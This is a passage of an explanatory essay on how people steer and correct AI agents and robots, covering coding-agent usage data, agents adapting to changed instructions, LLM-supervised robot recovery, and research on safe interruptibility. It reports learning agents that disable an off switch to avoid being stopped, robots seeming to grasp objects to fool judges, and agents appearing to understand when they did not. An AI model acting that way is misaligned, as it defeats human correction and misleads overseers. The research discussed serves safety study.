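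Some of this gain came from luring the weak opponent into mistakes, which has no equivalent when a person and a robot set a table together. Hamade and colleagues also used programs in place of people. When they replaced the partner with models of 23 individual players, the engine's median score fell to 53.3%, but it stayed clearly ahead with 18 of them. Engines designed for Maia lost when their partner played in a very different style. So an engine can learn to suit a weaker partner only if it has a reasonable model of that partner.

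Hamade and colleagues compare the coin-toss game to a self-driving car that may have to hand over control at any moment. Similarly, a robot arm would choose movements from which a person could easily take over, even if they are a little slower. This would help avoid the awkward starting positions that seem to make people steer badly during takeovers.

### From commanding movements to choosing aims

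Even if people should leave the movements to the machine, they can still choose what it does. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* sets out five roles for the user of a software agent, from planning the work and asking the agent for help to only observing it. The essay argues that developers choose the role, and that even a highly capable agent doesn't have to act alone. A developer can require it to consult the user before every action.

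Anthropic studied how people divided work with its coding agent in about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people, from October 2025 to April 2026. A language model read each session, listed the decisions in it, and recorded who had made each one. People made most of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, and left the agent most of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

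They did this with few instructions. A typical session had about four exchanges, and each instruction led to about ten agent actions. The agent took about eight actions at a time when people made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when it made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

People who knew more about the problem got better results. The model also rated how expert each person seemed at the task, which is different from being able to program. For example, an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can tell the agent exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and then spot the case it gets wrong.

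| | Novices | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Success confirmed by evidence such as passing tests | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Given up without any code after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

These figures compare sessions of the same kind, on the same subject and of similar value. Most of the benefit came from being competent, and being an expert added little more. Having a software job mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had confirmed success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

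The ratings may exaggerate the effect of expertise. One sign of expertise was that the person corrected the agent more than the agent corrected them, so a session that went well might make someone look more expert. The study also doesn't show whether anyone used the code afterwards. But the pattern fits the first two conditions, because people who understand the problem can notice that the result is wrong and say what would be better.

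Giving an agent more autonomy makes it harder to steer for people who can't put what they want into words. In one of the middle roles in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, the user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time. In the next role up, they may only be able to comment and ask for changes. Someone who could have nudged a robot's fork into place then has to describe the angle they want, which they can't do.

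### Changing the instructions midway

People also change their aims once they see a machine at work, and the machine then has to adjust. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested this with agents that carry out tasks on websites. They had a language model rewrite each of 165 tasks as an incomplete or mistaken request and a later message that added a requirement, corrected an error or withdrew a detail. The message arrived when the agent was about 60% of the way through.

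In one task, the agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user said that the trip should start from a place called Randyland. An agent that fails may acknowledge the message but leave the old starting point in the route planner, and then report times for the wrong journey. A successful agent changes the starting point and recalculates before it answers. The third condition therefore requires the agent both to understand the message and to find and redo everything it has already done on the old assumption.

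When the message added a requirement, the best of six models completed 55% of the tasks and the weakest completed 23%. When the message corrected an error, most models almost never succeeded without it, and the best succeeded more than half the time with it. Agents that adapted generally did so quickly, with most successes coming within about ten actions of the message.

Another test spread the missing information over up to three messages. The best model's success rate rose from 21% after one message to 42% after three. One model did slightly worse after the third message than after the second, possibly because the new information interfered with what it had already taken in.

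The experiment can't show how many failures came from the change of plan. The agents in the comparison runs never got the missing information, so some tasks may have been too hard even with a complete request from the start. All six models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so the low success rates no longer reflect what agents can do. The failure in the Randyland task is still worth testing for, because an agent's reply can suggest that it understood when it didn't.

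### A language model as the corrector

By late 2026, a language model could do much of an operator's correcting. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin et al., 2026) describes a team's entry in the BEHAVIOR Challenge, where a simulated robot does chores such as packing books and cooking. Each attempt is scored by the share of the task's goal conditions that the robot meets. The team trained one vision-language-action model (VLA) for all 100 tasks, then tried several ways to correct it.

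At first, a human operator took over from failed attempts at setting up a coffee station and recorded 70 recoveries. A policy trained with these recoveries scored 0.367, compared with 0.267 for one trained on demonstrations alone, but the difference could be due to chance. Collecting recoveries this way for all 100 tasks would have taken too long.

Next they gave the operator's job to two OpenAI language models, so that no person was involved in the corrective intervention. GPT-6.1 Sol watched the camera images and, when the robot stopped making progress, described how to recover. GPT-6 Astra then took control for up to 30 seconds, at most three times per attempt, before returning control to the VLA.

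The team could not credit any gain to the interventions. On one task, two supervised attempts scored 0.67, against 0.17 for the VLA alone, but in one of them Astra never took control. On two tasks that involved attaching parts, the robot scored 0 in all eight attempts, the same as without help. After each recovery, control went back to a VLA that couldn't do the precise step. A human operator would have had the same problem. The trial is too small and too dependent on a weak VLA to show that language models are bad at making corrections.

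Astra was good at the recoveries themselves. When the team turned failures into short exercises with a checkable goal, such as picking up a dropped object, Astra solved every one they tried, with some human oversight. They then let Astra control the robot for whole attempts at 14 tasks where the VLA was weak. It averaged 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the VLA. Each attempt took about 17 times as long as real time and cost tens of dollars. The simulation also paused while Astra was computing, whereas the real world would keep moving.

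Astra could notice failures, work out a better action and carry it out. But it had practised each task beforehand with software that reported which goal conditions, written by people, it had met. When it got stuck in practice, it studied recordings of people doing the same task. During the actual attempts, without the reports, Astra sometimes got stuck in a loop when a task looked finished but wasn't.

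The person's remaining job in such a system is to decide what counts as success. For a task like putting books in a box, the conditions for success are easy to write down, and a model can then practise without further help. Nobody can write down the conditions for a comfortable gait or an elegant backflip, so the model has no standard to practise against until someone supplies judgements. Machines can therefore take over the job of correcting sooner than the job of judging.

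### What a machine learns from being overridden

The third condition depends partly on how the machine learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward. Going outside therefore yields 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay in and sort boxes even on dry days, although the person only wanted to keep it out of the rain.

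Whether this happens depends on how the robot estimates the value of an action. Two standard rules differ in one term:

Q-learning: value = reward + discount × value of the best next action

Sarsa: value = reward + discount × value of the next action actually taken

Suppose the software records a shutdown as the robot's own action. Q-learning still values a trip by its best continuation, which is fetching a box, so the robot keeps going out. Sarsa averages in the shutdowns, so the robot stays inside. Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if it eventually acts as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. They proved that Q-learning has this property and that Sarsa has it after a small change.

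Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended this to other learning rules and other ways of changing a machine's actions. They tested four rules in two small simulated worlds. In one, a supervisor could stop the agent unless the agent first disabled its off switch. In the other, the agent could earn a little extra reward by drinking whisky, which made many of its later movements random.

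| Learning rule | What it takes into account | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best next action | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | The next action the policy would choose | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | The next action actually taken | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | The total reward earned | Yes | No |

The agents that left the switch alone did so because their learning rule ignores changes to their actions, which is also why they didn't avoid the whisky. The other two rules favour whatever earns more reward in practice, so an agent has a reason to avoid being stopped if interruptions reduce its reward, even if it has no desire to survive. Langlois and Everitt's proofs assume a small world in which the agent visits every situation repeatedly, so they don't show how a large pretrained model will behave.

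Learning nothing from an override is safer than resisting it, but it isn't enough to let a person steer. The Q-learning robot keeps going out in the rain, and somebody has to fetch it each time. To learn what the person wants, it has to treat the shutdown as evidence that being outside in the rain is bad, as in the noisy choice model. It could then lower its estimate for rainy trips and keep making the dry ones, if it can represent rain.

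Training methods that penalise a robot for being interrupted come close to this, but the robot can avoid takeovers either by doing the task well or by avoiding situations in which people tend to step in. A reward for human control can have the opposite effect. In the Q-OIL example, a badly designed bonus would teach a robot to get stuck and wait for help.

### Can people still tell when to steer?

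One view is that people will still steer more capable machines, but by choosing aims rather than methods. In coding, people have handed over most decisions about how to do the work and kept most decisions about what to do. They needed to understand the problem but didn't need to be programmers, and each instruction from an expert set off more than twice as many actions as one from a novice. If this continues, a person's choice of aims will have more effect as machines improve, and will still be just as necessary.

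The other view is that people will lose the ability to tell when to steer. The weaker chess program had useful moves that no realistic manager could pick out, and people who were poor at spotting fake reviews overruled the AI in the wrong cases. Judges have preferred a robot hand that only seemed to hold an object, and most paid testers approved a dangerous command from a coding agent. People also learn to recognise mistakes partly by doing the work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* warns that they may lose skills and recommends leaving them some tasks that the agent could do. In Anthropic's data, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% in seven months, which is good news about the agents but may leave people with less practice at finding faults.

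The evidence supports the first view where a person experiences the result directly. Someone eating with a robot arm can tell when it brings the wrong bite, however capable the arm becomes, and someone wearing an exoskeleton can tell when a gait feels bad. The second view is more convincing where mistakes are hard to see. A shop owner who asks an agent for a website can see that the checkout button is missing, but not that the site stores customers' passwords insecurely. An engineer who reads the code might notice, as long as engineers still read enough code to recognize insecure storage.
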